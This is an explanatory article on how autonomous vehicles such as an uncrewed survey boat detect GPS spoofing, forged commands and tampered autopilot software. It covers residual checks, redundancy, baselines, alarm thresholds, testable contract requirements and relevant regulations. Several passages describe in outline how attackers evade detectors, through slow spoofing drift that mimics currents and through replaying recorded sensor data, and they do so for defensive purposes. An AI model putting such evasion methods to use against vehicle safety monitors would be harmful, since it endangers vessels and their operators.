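# How autonomous systems detect their own spoofing and intrusion: self-monitoring, redundancy and baseline comparison

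## What self-detection of intrusion means

Self-detection of intrusion is the ability of an autonomous system to find out, through its own checks, that someone is faking its inputs, has changed its software or has taken over its controls, and to tell its operator. An *autonomous system* is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions for some time without a person directing each one, such as a drone, a ship, a warehouse robot or a software agent with access to a company's files. The *operator* is the person responsible for the system while it runs, whether on site or far away. *Self-monitoring* means the checks a system runs on its own inputs, software and behaviour while it works.

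Self-detection of intrusion draws on two older fields. Control engineers have worked for more than forty years on finding broken sensors and motors, and security specialists have long looked for intruders on computer networks. A vehicle under attack needs both kinds of knowledge because an attack that starts in software may have physical consequences, such as a ship running aground.

### A survey boat and three attacks on it

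An uncrewed boat that measures the depth of the seabed near the edge of a shipping channel can serve as an example. Such boats are now ordinary equipment. *Uncrewed Systems for Hydrographic Surveying*, a page from the American ocean agency NOAA, describes craft that work under remote control or along pre-programmed routes, sometimes over the horizon, for a few hours to several days. The boat in this example carries a satellite navigation receiver, an inertial unit (gyroscopes and accelerometers that sense its motion), a log that measures its speed through the water, a compass, a radar and a radio link to shore. One remote operator watches ten boats like it. Fifty metres east of the boat's survey line, the seabed rises to a bank that lies under water and so does not show on the radar.

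Suppose an attacker nearby transmits counterfeit satellite signals. Civil GPS signals are not encrypted, and a false signal slightly stronger than the real one is enough to capture a drone's receiver, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues, 2025). The boat's receiver now reports a drift to the west, so the autopilot steers east and the boat heads for the bank, although every component is working as designed. This is *spoofing*, which means feeding a system false signals or messages that it accepts as real. *Spoofing*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes false signals that corrupt the receiver's measurements, such as a signal's arrival time, from false data that corrupt the calculation made with those measurements. MITRE's *Spoofing*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks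 on spacecraft, also covers forged time stamps, sensor readings and messages on internal networks, any of which can trigger a manoeuvre without any change to the flight software.

In another attack, the boat receives a radio command to leave its line and go to a new position. The format is correct, but the sender is not the operator. This is *unauthorised access*, which NIST describes as gaining "logical or physical access without permission" to a system or its data. If the sender also forged the operator's identity, the message is a spoof too.

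The slowest of the three attacks may begin weeks before the boat leaves harbour. Shrestha and colleagues describe how an attacker can obtain a manufacturer's official update, take it apart, modify it, reassemble it and get it installed, giving the attacker complete control of the vehicle. With the altered autopilot, the boat might then survey normally until a day the attacker has chosen.

*Intrusion* means any unauthorised access to, or change of, a system's software, data or controls. The hostile command and the altered autopilot are both intrusions. The false satellite signals are strictly not, since nobody has entered the system. One NIST definition of *intrusion* is based on gaining or attempting access, but another includes any attempt to compromise a resource's integrity, which would cover the false signals too. The narrow sense is more useful to an engineer, because spoofing can steer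 a boat aground while every check on its software passes.

### Why the boat needs checks of its own

A boat needs passwords, encryption and signed updates, but they cannot keep out every attacker. Nothing on the boat can stop a stranger from transmitting on the satellite frequencies. For software, NIST's *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* assumes that an adversary will get past the defences, and it notes that intruders have gone unnoticed for months or years. *Foundational PNT Profile* (Brule, Grayson and colleagues, 2026), a draft guide to navigation and timing services, likewise warns that its recommendations will not stop every manipulation, and it lists detection as a function separate from protection.

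On a crewed vessel, people do some of the detecting. A University of Edinburgh (2025) research project outline says that experienced humans are good at knowing when a system is going wrong, and that designers of autonomous systems must build this intuition into the algorithms. *The growing risks to maritime safety*, issued by coastal states and published by the UK government, lists properly trained crew among the answers to satellite interference, but the survey boat has no crew.

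Human crews can also miss navigation errors. In *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, Bhatti and Humphreys describe the 1995 grounding of the cruise liner Royal Majesty. A cable came off the GPS antenna, and the receiver began estimating the ship's position from compass and speed alone. The error grew to 31 km. The crew mistook one buoy for another, ignored the absence of a second, and carried on even when a lookout reported blue and white water ahead. No attacker was involved. The crew still had several chances to notice the error, whereas the survey boat can detect one only through the checks its designers build in.

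An operator on shore cannot make up for what the boat fails to detect. Radio links at sea may be slow or drop out, which is why Bezemskij, Loukas and colleagues, in *Behaviour-based anomaly detection of cyber-physical attacks on a robotic vehicle*, made on-board detection a design requirement for their robot. Operators also have limited attention. *Scaling the Uncrewed Fleet*, an article in the trade journal Marine Technology News, describes a move from one operator per vessel to one operator for several, and warns of cognitive overload. Even an attentive operator with a perfect link sees the position that the boat has computed from the false signals, so the shore display shows the boat exactly on its planned course.

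The boat also acts on bad data immediately. If a spoofer shifts the reported position by half a metre per second, a speed that Bhatti and Humphreys used in a trial at sea, the boat reaches the bank in 100 seconds, and the operator may be watching one of the other nine boats during that time.

### Three comparisons

No sensor measures "attack". A detector can only compare two things that ought to agree, and there are three comparisons to choose from.

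One way a system can detect intrusion is by comparing its present state with a *baseline*, a record, rule set or model of its normal state. For example, before launch, the owner of an autonomous boat can compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the autopilot program, a short number that changes if anyone alters a single character of the code. The boat then recomputes the fingerprint at every start and checks that it matches the original. A baseline can also be a range of normal values. The robot that Bezemskij and colleagues built drove down a 28-metre corridor several times while its software learned the normal range of each sensor and network signal. The software then counted how many later values fell outside those ranges.

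Another check compares a reading with a model's prediction. At survey speed, ten degrees of rudder should turn the boat at, say, three degrees per second. If the gyroscope reports half a degree per second, the *residual*, which is the reading *y* minus the prediction *ŷ*, is −2.5 degrees per second. The rudder may have jammed, the gyroscope may not be working, or someone may have interfered with either.

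The remaining comparison is between one source and an independent source. For example, if a ship's radar measures 400 metres to a charted beacon, but the satellite receiver's position puts the beacon 460 metres away, at least one of them is wrong. Having more than one source for the same information is *redundancy*, and its value depends on the sources being independent. After the Royal Majesty accident, spare satellite receivers became standard on ships, but Bhatti and Humphreys point out that false signals would affect both the main unit and the spare. A fault or attack that hits several supposedly independent sources together is a *common cause*.

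In practice, designers combine these comparisons. Bhatti and Humphreys's detector predicts a ship's position from a motion model, the compass and the speed log, then compares that prediction with the satellite position, so it uses both a model and an independent source. Checks like this would not detect an altered autopilot that has so far steered correctly, and a matching software fingerprint provides no evidence about the satellite signals.

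### Faults and attacks

A mismatch may have an innocent cause. During the corridor experiments, the robot's detector raised repeated alarms when no attack was under way. Bezemskij and colleagues found that vibration had loosened the screws of a wheel holder. The detector had correctly flagged a problem but could not identify it.

Faults and attacks both cause deviations, but only an attacker can choose the size, direction and timing of a deviation to evade the detector. Bhatti and Humphreys therefore treat spoofing as a special kind of sensor fault whose behaviour the attacker partly controls. In 2013, with the captain's consent, they spoofed a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean using false signals that imitated the sideways push of an ocean current. The captain steered to keep the displayed position within 200 metres of the route, which took the real yacht beyond that limit. When they later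 ran their detector on the recorded data, it gave no alarm before the yacht passed the 200-metre limit at a drift of 0.5 metres per second. At a drift of 2 metres per second, it detected the spoofing before the next limit, at 700 metres, in four of the five test timings they tried.

A *stealthy attack* is designed to keep its deviations below the level at which the detector reacts. *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (Xue, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple method in which the attacker records sensor readings during normal operation, then plays them back to the controller while sending the machine harmful commands. The readings match the prediction, so the residual stays near zero. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) assumes an attacker with full knowledge of the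 machine, its controller and its detector. Few real attackers know that much, but the assumption is sensible for a designer because a detector that depends on keeping its workings secret won't stay safe for long.

Telling a fault from an attack matters because the remedies differ. If the boat's receiver has failed, the right response is to switch to the spare, but if someone is spoofing it, the spare reports the same false position and switching wastes time. Roy and Dey (2023) propose a test in *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks*. It estimates the unexplained push on a machine and classifies it as an attack or a fault, depending on whether it is closer to the pushes that hostile commands could produce or to those that known faults produce. The test worked in two simulated cases, assuming that faults and attacks never coincide and that the sensor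 readings have not been falsified. However refined the calculation, the test cannot tell the two apart where hostile commands can exactly reproduce the push of a fault. For example, a boat turns the same way whether its rudder has jammed to port or an attacker is holding it there.

Evidence from outside the machine can settle some of these cases. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, looked for impossible movements in the positions broadcast by over 367,000 vessels and found at least 22 regions with strong evidence of spoofing. They reasoned that outside interference displaces many ships in an area together, while a single odd track may come from a faulty transponder or a crew that falsifies its own position. A lone survey boat often has no nearby ships to compare itself with, so it should raise the alarm on any serious deviation before trying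 to identify the cause.

### Where to set the threshold

Waves, currents and sensor noise constantly cause small deviations, so a detector needs a *threshold*, the size of deviation at which it raises an alarm. Three quantities describe how well the threshold works. The first is the number of *missed attacks*, which do their harm before any alarm. The second is the *false alarm rate*, the number of alarms per hour of operation when there is no attack. The third is the *detection delay*, the time from the start of an attack to the alarm.

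Plotting how often each residual size occurs gives two bell-shaped curves, one for normal operation and one, farther to the right, for operation under attack. They overlap because rough conditions without an attack can produce residuals as large as those from an attack in calm conditions. The detection threshold is a vertical line through the overlap. Normal residuals above it cause false alarms, and attack residuals below it go undetected. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse.

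Some invented but plausible numbers give the trade its scale. Once a minute the boat predicts its position from its last satellite fix, its compass and its log, and compares the prediction with the new fix. In normal work the sideways residual averages zero and scatters with a standard deviation of 5 metres. A fast spoofer adds 15 metres of drift a minute and reaches the bank after three checks; a slow one adds 5 metres a minute and needs ten. If each check's error is independent of the last, and only errors that would send the boat towards the bank count, the bell curves give these results:

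| Threshold | False alarms, one boat | False alarms, ten boats | Fast attack missed | Slow attack missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1.4 an hour | one every 4 minutes | 0.4% | 18% |
| 15 m | one every 12 hours | one every 74 minutes | 13% | 79% |
| 20 m | one every 22 days | one every 2 days | 60% | 99% |

An operator who gets a false alarm every four minutes will soon stop reading the alarms. A 20-metre threshold gives the operator few false alarms, but it also makes attacks easier to hide. The last column is worrying because it depends on the attacker's choices. The defender can measure the left curve by running the boat on ordinary days, but the attacker determines the position of the right curve, and a patient attacker can make it overlap the left one to avoid detection.

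Bhatti and Humphreys set their threshold from the false alarm rate alone. With a test every 250 seconds and one false alarm allowed per month, about one normal test in 10,000 may exceed the threshold. How well this protects a ship depends on how much room it has. For a 200-metre corridor, they calculated a chance of about 90% that the worst-case attack would push the ship out undetected. A threshold that is sound for one purpose can be useless for another. Raymaker and colleagues flagged positions on land, speeds above 60 knots and any position more than 5 km from the prediction. They avoided a limit tighter than 5 km because ordinary errors can reach hundreds of metres and it would have added false positives. They then required 70% of the data points in a half-hour window to be anomalous. These criteria suit mapping spoofing worldwide, but a survey boat 50 metres from a bank would run aground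 long before it met them.

Better information makes normal and attacked runs easier to tell apart, which moving the detection threshold cannot do. Bezemskij and colleagues measured this with a score that summarizes a detector's performance over all thresholds, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Against a rogue device that flooded the robot's internal network, their first version scored 0.406, worse than guessing. They then gave less weight to the kinds of anomaly that also appeared in normal runs, and the score rose to 0.875. This attack was conspicuous, and they expected lower detection rates against an attacker who replayed data recorded during the same mission.

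## Writing requirements that can be tested

Somebody has to choose the boat's threshold before anyone builds the detector. That choice belongs in a *requirement*, a written statement of what the system must do, which the buyer can hold the builder to. No trial could show that a boat fails the requirement "The boat shall resist spoofing", because it specifies no attack and no limit. It also covers only protection, so a builder could comply by fitting a better antenna, and the boat would still be unable to detect an attack that gets past the antenna.

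Laws and military directives focus mostly on keeping attackers out. Some also require detection, but they don't include the numbers a tester would need to pass or fail a machine.

### Military rules

The most detailed military text is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also called Directive 3000.09. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but excludes unarmed platforms, such as a navy's survey boat. Designers must provide cybersecurity and *anti-tamper mechanisms* (features that make hardware or software hard to open up and alter) in proportion to the harm that unauthorised interference with the weapon could cause. Weapons that use AI must also withstand spoofing. Operators must get "transparent feedback on system status".

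All of this except the feedback is protection, and a weapon can only report what its checks detect. If nothing on board compares the satellite position with another source, the status screen will show a spoofed position with a green light, and the builder can fairly claim to have hidden nothing.

The directive addresses detection indirectly. Its definition of *failure* includes cyberattacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming and spoofing alongside ordinary malfunctions, so every duty to reduce failures also covers attacks. Before a weapon that needs senior approval enters service, officials must also verify that a monitoring regime is in place to identify changes in the weapon's surroundings, data inputs and use that could contribute to failures. The clause doesn't require the weapon to do this monitoring itself. A programme office could satisfy it by reviewing data from the whole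 fleet every few months, and would then miss a spoofer who is active for one afternoon.

The directive's definition of minimising failure is a good model. It means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while the weapon still does its job, and expressly does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging a target. A detector's designer faces the same kind of trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. The directive also makes the department's head of research responsible for overseeing "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that do not use AI, and for establishing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for the autonomy. It does not state those thresholds.

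The 2023 wording may change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. According to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, the memorandum also requires AI systems themselves to have *controllability*, meaning that people can monitor a system's outcomes and take corrective action. This is closer to self-monitoring than anything in the 2023 text, but it would still not be enough for the survey boat, because the shore display would show nothing wrong until the keel touched the bank.

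International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose parties decide by consensus. In 2019 they adopted eleven guiding principles. Under one of them, states developing or acquiring such weapons should consider physical security and other safeguards, including cybersecurity against hacking and data spoofing. This principle is weak because states need only consider safeguards, and it concerns protection rather than detection, but it does cover both kinds of attack.

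The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) keeps a running draft of a possible agreement. The version of 18 December 2025, *Rolling text* (2025), has no clause on hacking, spoofing or detecting either, yet several of its clauses depend on detection. States should ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in a timely manner, which is of little use unless somebody notices a reason to do so. States should also ensure that the weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, but the drafters had machine learning in mind, not modification by an intruder. The duty to investigate incidents that may have broken the laws of war would be hard to carry out if the weapon kept no evidence of whether its position reading was false.

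There is time to fill the gap, because the CCW's experts have 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. States will decide only afterwards whether the instrument will be binding. The CCW's Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, after opposition from the United States, Russia and others, the legal news service Jurist reported.

### Civil rules

Car makers have the clearest duty to detect attacks. UN Regulation 155, in force since January 2021, requires manufacturers to equip each vehicle type with measures that detect and prevent cyberattacks, support the manufacturer's monitoring, and preserve data for forensic analysis. Its list of threats includes forged satellite navigation messages. The European Union has applied the regulation to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. Manufacturers must report to the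 approval authority at least once a year, which helps find weaknesses across a fleet but doesn't help the person in the car.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and covers machines such as warehouse robots, but not seagoing vessels. It requires a machine to collect evidence of any intervention, legitimate or not, in its safety-related software. A builder can meet this requirement with a log. Investigators could then use the log after an accident to establish that someone had replaced a robot's software, but the regulation does not require the robot to alert anyone when the change happens.

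Article 15 of the EU's AI Act goes further in one respect by explicitly listing detection. Providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. When the Act was passed in 2024, this requirement was due to apply from August 2026 for most high-risk systems and from August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

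The International Maritime Organization (IMO) has been preparing a code for autonomous ships, with a voluntary version scheduled for May 2026 and a mandatory one scheduled to be in force from 2032. The code is meant for cargo ships large enough to come under the main convention on safety at sea, so it would not cover a small survey boat. The IMO's 2017 guidelines on cyber risk include detection alongside protection and recommend detecting a cyber event "in a timely manner", but a tester would need a specific time limit.

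American rules for drones flown beyond the pilot's sight are at an earlier stage. Operators of small drones currently need a waiver for such flights. In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration proposed a general rule, Part 108, to replace case-by-case permission. The proposal's cybersecurity provisions deal mainly with preventing unauthorised access to the aircraft and the operator's systems.

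It is reasonable that Regulation 155 sets no detection times, because it covers everything from hatchbacks to lorries, and a time that suits a lorry on a motorway would be wrong for one in a depot. A general rule can require detection, but only someone who knows the particular machine and where it works, normally the buyer, can decide how fast detection must be.

### Questions into contract terms

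Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) offer buyers a starting point in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, a study from CNA, a research centre that works for the US Navy. They collected 565 possible risks from hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons, and phrased each risk as a question. They wanted to turn ethical principles, which no court or contracting officer can enforce, into contract terms. A buyer rewrites the question "Can the system do X?" as a "shall statement": "The system shall do X." If the delivered system doesn't do X, the vendor generally doesn't get paid.

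Nobody could afford to meet all 565 requirements. The buyer discards those that do not apply and divides the rest into must-haves and nice-to-haves. If money runs out before a must-have is met, the buyer has to find more money, relax the requirement and accept the added risk, or stop the programme. The commander who takes delivery inherits any remaining risk.

Several of the questions concern self-detection. One is whether the system can detect an enemy's attempts to take command from its operator, and notify the operator. Others concern the means of detection, namely whether the system constantly checks that its control link is available and whether it can verify that a request to transfer control comes from someone authorized to make it. The last matters most for the survey boat, because only the sender's identity distinguishes the hostile radio command from a legitimate one.

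Another question is whether the system can detect both sharp and gradual changes in its own performance, and alert the operator according to how critical they are. Almost any check will catch a sharp change, such as a position that jumps half a kilometre between two fixes. A spoofer who shifts the position slowly causes a gradual change, in which no single reading looks odd. A builder told only to "detect abnormal performance" may design for the jump and never consider the drift. Stumborg and colleagues ask the same question about changes in the system's surroundings. Both questions are useful because a boat that has begun to steer oddly may have a faulty autopilot or may only have entered a stronger current.

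They also ask whether the system has self-monitoring sensors that can detect and communicate internal conditions likely to lead to harm. That covers an overheating motor or a failing gyroscope, but not false satellite signals, which leave every internal condition healthy. The questions on redundancy concern whether critical systems have enough backups for performance to decline gradually instead of collapsing, and whether the system can sense a failure or battle damage and switch to a spare. But a spare satellite receiver doesn't help against a spoofer, so a buyer who copies the question into a contract should specify an *independent* source of position. Otherwise, the builder could meet the requirement with two identical receivers.

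The study also includes the question of whether the rate of false positives, or false alarms, is known and below a predefined limit. It includes the same question for false negatives, which are missed attacks. These questions are the closest the study comes to what a tester needs, although the buyer still has to set the limit.

However, changing a question into a "shall statement" does not make it testable. The study's example, a system that "shall recognize" symbols such as the Red Cross, does not specify the distance, the lighting or how often the system must succeed. A vendor could show the system one large, clean flag at noon and claim to have met the requirement. "The boat shall detect attempts to seize control and notify the operator" has the same weakness. A boat could meet this requirement as written even if it caught only one crude attempt in ten, notified the operator an hour late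 and raised forty false alarms a day.

### A requirement in six parts

A testable requirement specifies what the "shall statement" leaves open. For an attack detector, this means six items: the attack, the observable sign that should reveal it, the maximum detection delay, the maximum false alarm rate, the content of the alert, and the action the system takes if no one responds. The following examples specify these items for two of the attacks on the boat, using invented values. The delays for the false position come from a calculation given below.

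| Part | False satellite position | Hostile command |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Counterfeit signals move the reported position sideways at 0.25 to 1 m/s | A correctly formatted radio command from someone other than the operator orders the boat off its line |
| Observable sign | The satellite position departs from the one predicted from compass and speed log | The command fails the check of the sender's identity |
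| Maximum detection delay | 25 s at 1 m/s and 205 s at 0.25 m/s, in 95 of 100 trials | Before the boat carries out the command, in every trial |
| Maximum false alarm rate | One per boat per day | One per boat per month |
| Content of the alert | "Position unreliable", the size and direction of the mismatch, the distance to the nearest hazard | The command, its time of arrival, the reason for refusing it |
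| Action if no one answers | After 20 s, turn away from the bank by compass and slow down, keeping clear of traffic by radar | Continue the last plan that the operator confirmed |

The requirement should name the attack, because otherwise the vendor will choose an easy one. It should also state the observable sign, so that the designer has to say which comparison will reveal the attack. Sometimes none of the boat's instruments could reveal it, and it is better to learn this while drafting the requirement than at sea. The detection delay needs a success rate, because noise makes detection a matter of chance and a single good run proves little. It also needs a false alarm rate, because an alarm that sounds continuously would meet any limit on delay.

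The alert in the left-hand column reports an unreliable position without mentioning spoofing, because the boat shouldn't use its 25 seconds to tell an attack from a fault. Evidence about human attention is needed to determine how operators respond to such a message and how far the boat should act alone, and that evidence belongs in a discussion of alert design.

A limit in seconds would be meaningless for the altered autopilot, because this attack may start weeks before departure. The sensible deadline is an event: the boat shall report any change to the autopilot program before its motors will start. This covers changes made in harbour, but a buyer who fears changes during a voyage has to add a second check with its own time limit.

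### A time budget for the boat

The 25 and 205 seconds come from subtraction. Suppose the boat's next survey line runs 60 metres from the bank. A false drift of 1 m/s puts the boat on the bank after 60 seconds. Not all of that time is available for detection, because the operator needs perhaps 20 seconds to read the alert and respond, and the boat needs 15 seconds to turn away:

detection time = margin ÷ drift speed − operator's time − turning time

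60 ÷ 1 − 20 − 15 = 25 seconds

At a drift of 0.25 m/s the boat takes 240 seconds to reach the bank, and the same 35 seconds come off:

60 ÷ 0.25 − 20 − 15 = 205 seconds

The drift in the slower attack is a quarter as fast, but the detector has about eight times as long, because the operator's response and the turn take 35 seconds in either case. At a drift of about 1.7 m/s, the boat reaches the bank in 35 seconds, which leaves no time for detection. To avoid the bank in such an attack, the boat must either turn without waiting for its operator or follow a survey line farther from the bank. With a line 100 metres from the bank, a drift of 1 m/s would leave 65 seconds for detection.

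A budget like this can rule out a design before anyone builds it. The detector described earlier compared the boat's position with a prediction once a minute. If a spoofer starts a 1 m/s drift just after one check, the boat will be on the bank by the next, whatever the threshold. Bhatti and Humphreys's detector ran a test every 250 seconds, which suited a ship with hundreds of metres to spare but would be too slow for either drift here.

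The once-a-minute detector has some chance of catching the slower drift in time. Three checks fall within 205 seconds even if the attack starts just after a check, and each must detect 15 metres of new drift against noise with a standard deviation of 5 metres. Keeping false alarms to one per boat per day, or one in 1,440 checks, requires a threshold of about 16 metres. At that threshold the detector misses the attack in about 19 trials out of 100, but the requirement allows only five. Lowering the threshold to about 13.3 metres reduces the misses to five but raises false alarms to between five and six per boat per day, or roughly one every 26 minutes for the operator of ten boats.

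So the detector fails, and the buyer can see by how much. The buyer then has the choices that Stumborg and colleagues set out for any must-have requirement: pay for a better source of comparison that reduces the 5-metre noise, accept in writing more false alarms or more missed attacks, or stop surveying so close to the bank.

Checking more often does not fix the design on its own. With a check every 20 seconds, a drift of 1 m/s adds 20 metres between checks. But the detector now runs 4,320 checks a day, so limiting false alarms to one a day raises the threshold to 17.5 metres. If the noise stays the same, the detector still fails to detect about three in ten attacks within the 25 seconds, even when the attack begins at a good moment for the defender.

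### Are the numbers too precise?

An experienced seafarer might find this arithmetic a little comic. Nobody knows how fast a spoofer will move the boat. The twenty seconds allowed for the operator is a guess, and it may be a bad one if the operator is busy with another boat. Wind and tide will change the turning time. Subtracting one guess from another to get "25 seconds" makes the result look more certain than any of its inputs, and a buyer may believe that a boat that passes the test is safe.

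The complaint about the inputs is fair, but the boat will still use these numbers if the contract omits them, because every detector has a threshold and every checking routine has an interval. If the buyer does not derive them from the distance to the bank, a programmer will pick them for some other reason, perhaps because they kept the alarms quiet during a demonstration, and no one will be able to say afterwards what assumptions they were based on. If the buyer writes down a guess, someone who knows the harbour can at least challenge it.

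The arithmetic also shows which guesses matter. If the operator takes 40 seconds instead of 20, the slow-drift budget falls from 205 seconds to 185, which hardly affects the design, but the fast-drift budget falls from 25 seconds to 5. If the operator takes 45 seconds, no fast-drift budget is left. It is therefore worth measuring how long real operators take with ten real boats before signing the contract, while timing the turn to a tenth of a second would be wasted effort. It is also sensible to round the 25-second budget down to 20 in the contract and keep the other five seconds in reserve.

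The worry about misplaced confidence is harder to answer. A six-part requirement describes how the boat must behave under a named attack, but a real attacker may use a different one. A builder who knows that the test will use drifts of exactly 0.25 and 1 m/s can also tune the detector to those two speeds, leaving it to perform badly at 0.6 m/s. The table therefore gives a range. The testers should choose speeds within it, work out the permitted delay for each from the same formula, and keep their choice from the builder until the day of the trial.

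## Recording a baseline and keeping it valid

The calculations for the survey boat assumed that its sideways residual scatters by 5 metres in normal work. On a real boat, someone has to measure this scatter and record it as part of the baseline. If the measurement is wrong, the threshold will be wrong too, even if the buyer worked out the time budget carefully.

### From user profiles to a "sense of self"

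Comparing a computer's activity with its own past goes back to the 1980s. Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) is based on the assumption that someone who breaks into a computer will use it in unusual ways. The model keeps a statistical profile of each user, such as when they log in and which programs they run, and reports activity that departs from it, so it needs no list of known attacks. But people change their habits, so the profiles must be updated, and an intruder who behaves much like the account's owner will go unnoticed.

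Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, profiled programs instead of people. A program does its damage through *system calls*, requests to the operating system such as opening a file or starting another program. Because a program's code rarely changes, short runs of these calls should look much the same every time. The researchers therefore recorded pairs of calls, noting which call followed which within a window of a few calls. In their example, a run of eight calls contains 18 pairs. Replacing one call produced four pairs that were not in the record, a mismatch of 22%.

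Their main test used sendmail, a program that delivers email. They sent 112 artificial messages of varying length, content and destination, which produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 entries in the record. Almost no new patterns appeared after the first 3,000 calls. With a window of six calls, successful attacks on sendmail and on a printing program gave mismatches of 0.3% to 4.2%. A harmless fault, with two mailboxes endlessly forwarding the same message to each other, gave 1.8%, more than some of the attacks. Forrest and colleagues could therefore use the record to detect that something was wrong but not whether anyone had caused it, as with the loose wheel on Bezemskij and colleagues' robot. They also expected to miss intruders who used a stolen account, and attacks in which the program made only its normal calls.

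### Five kinds of baseline

A record of system calls is one kind of baseline among several. The survey boat could use any of these five:

| Baseline | Example on the boat | What it catches | What it misses | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact record | Fingerprint of the autopilot program; list of its settings | Any later change to the recorded items, however small | False signals, forged commands, changes made before the recording | A new record after every legitimate change |
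| Written rules | "Stay inside the survey area"; "never exceed 3 m/s" | Any breach of a rule, even in a new kind of attack | Harmful behaviour that breaks no rule | An expert's time, again whenever the job changes |
| Physical model | Ten degrees of rudder should turn the boat at three degrees per second | Readings and movements that do not fit the physics | Deviations smaller than the model's own error | Sea trials, repeated after changes to hull, load or motor |
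| Learned from normal operation | Usual ranges and combinations of all signals over many surveys | Unfamiliar patterns, including ones nobody thought of | Attacks that resemble normal work or were under way during recording | A lot of data, and new recordings when conditions change |
| Similar machines | Behaviour of the operator's other nine boats | One boat behaving unlike the rest | An attack on all the boats together | Data links, and boats doing comparable work |

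None of these would detect all three attacks on the boat. The exact record is the best defence against the altered autopilot, if it predates the alteration. A rule about the survey area would stop the hostile command only if the command sent the boat outside that area. It gives no protection against spoofing, because the boat checks the rule against its reported position, which the spoofer controls. To detect the false position, the boat needs a physical model, a learned baseline or another boat nearby. A later section explains how to compute the residuals for the physical model.

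### The case for learned baselines

The main argument for a learned baseline is that nobody has to know the attack in advance. Bezemskij and colleagues point out that defenders of ordinary networks may see millions of variations of one attack in a year, so it makes sense to train a detector on past attacks. Attacks on vehicles are rarer, and their effects vary by vehicle type. A detector trained on old examples does badly when a new kind of attack arrives, but every owner can record normal operation.

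In the same group's first experiment, the software learned a baseline without any information about which sensor produced which channel of data. For *Threat Evaluation Based on Automatic Sensor Signal Characterisation and Anomaly Detection*, Bezemskij, Anthony and colleagues drove their robot down its corridor five times and recorded 17 channels. For each channel, the software stored eleven characteristics, such as the highest value, the scatter and the number of spikes of various sizes. The researchers then held a magnet near the compass for 40 seconds during a run. The heading jumped and then lost its usual wobble of a degree or two. Ten of the compass's eleven characteristics went outside their learned limits.

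The robot's overall score, the sum of the deviations on all channels, was 46 for the learning runs, 54 for a normal test and 114 for the attack. A threshold of 46 would have caught the attack but also raised a false alarm on the normal test. To avoid this, the researchers allowed a certain number of anomalies, chosen by looking at the normal test runs. Those runs therefore cannot be used to estimate how often the detector would raise false alarms on a new day.

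In the later experiment, Bezemskij and colleagues added a second round of learning, which gave each kind of anomaly a weight equal to one minus its average frequency in five normal runs. An anomaly that appeared in four of the five runs would get a weight of 0.2, and one that never appeared would get 1. Detection of the rogue device depended on this weighting. It also raised the score for the magnet attack from 0.938 to 1, while an attack that injected previously recorded data packets scored 1 with or without it. The detector could also raise an alarm when there were too few anomalies, a sensible precaution against attacks that make readings unnaturally clean. The experiment took place in one corridor, though, and the robot would have needed retraining to work anywhere else.

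Fraser, Al-Rubaye and colleagues tested learned baselines against satellite spoofing in *Enhancing the Security of Unmanned Aerial Systems using Digital-Twin Technology*. They used public flight logs from six drones, with between 1,163 and 3,858 normal data points per drone and about 45 points from a flight during which someone spoofed the receiver for 30 seconds. Each point held 88 values, such as airspeed, pitch and position. They trained six kinds of model on normal flights only.

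The best methods were *autoencoders*, neural networks that compress the readings into a few numbers and then try to rebuild them. A network trained on normal flights is bad at rebuilding readings from abnormal ones, so the size of its error can be used to trigger an alarm. The best autoencoder overall flagged 99.5% of the spoofed points, and 97.7% of its alarms were correct. Three older statistical methods flagged 62% to 80% of the spoofed points, and 56% to 79% of their alarms were correct.

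These results are less reassuring for a survey boat than they look. The best autoencoder's threshold was 20 standard deviations above its average error on normal flights, which suggests that the spoofing was conspicuous. Fraser and colleagues also checked their thresholds on some of the spoofed data, which an owner preparing for an unknown attack would not have, and they acknowledge that the flights lacked variety. The best autoencoder still misclassified about one point in 400. A boat that checked its position once a minute and got normal readings wrong at that rate would raise three or four false alarms a day, while the contract allows one.

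### The case for written rules

When a boat breaks a written rule, the alarm can name the rule. An operator can learn what has happened and roughly what to do from "Speed 4.1 m/s, limit 3 m/s", but not from "Anomaly score 114". Autoencoders can make alarms more informative because they compute a separate error for each signal, so the display can list the signals with the largest errors. An operator would then know that, say, an aircraft's reported climb rate was odd, but still not why.

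Rules also cause fewer false alarms when the system does something unusual but harmless. The University of York publishes guidance from ALADDIN, a project on detecting faults in marine robots. The project's *2.2.4.1 Verification of sensing requirements* describes a 19-day trial off Mallorca in July 2021 with an underwater glider, a robot that travels by sinking and rising on small wings. The learned detector had been trained on data from earlier deployments. At the start of the trial, the glider dived at 30 degrees, then at 18. Neither angle was in the training data, and the detector returned high anomaly scores both times, although nothing was wrong. A rule allowing any angle from 15 to 35 degrees would not have raised an alarm.

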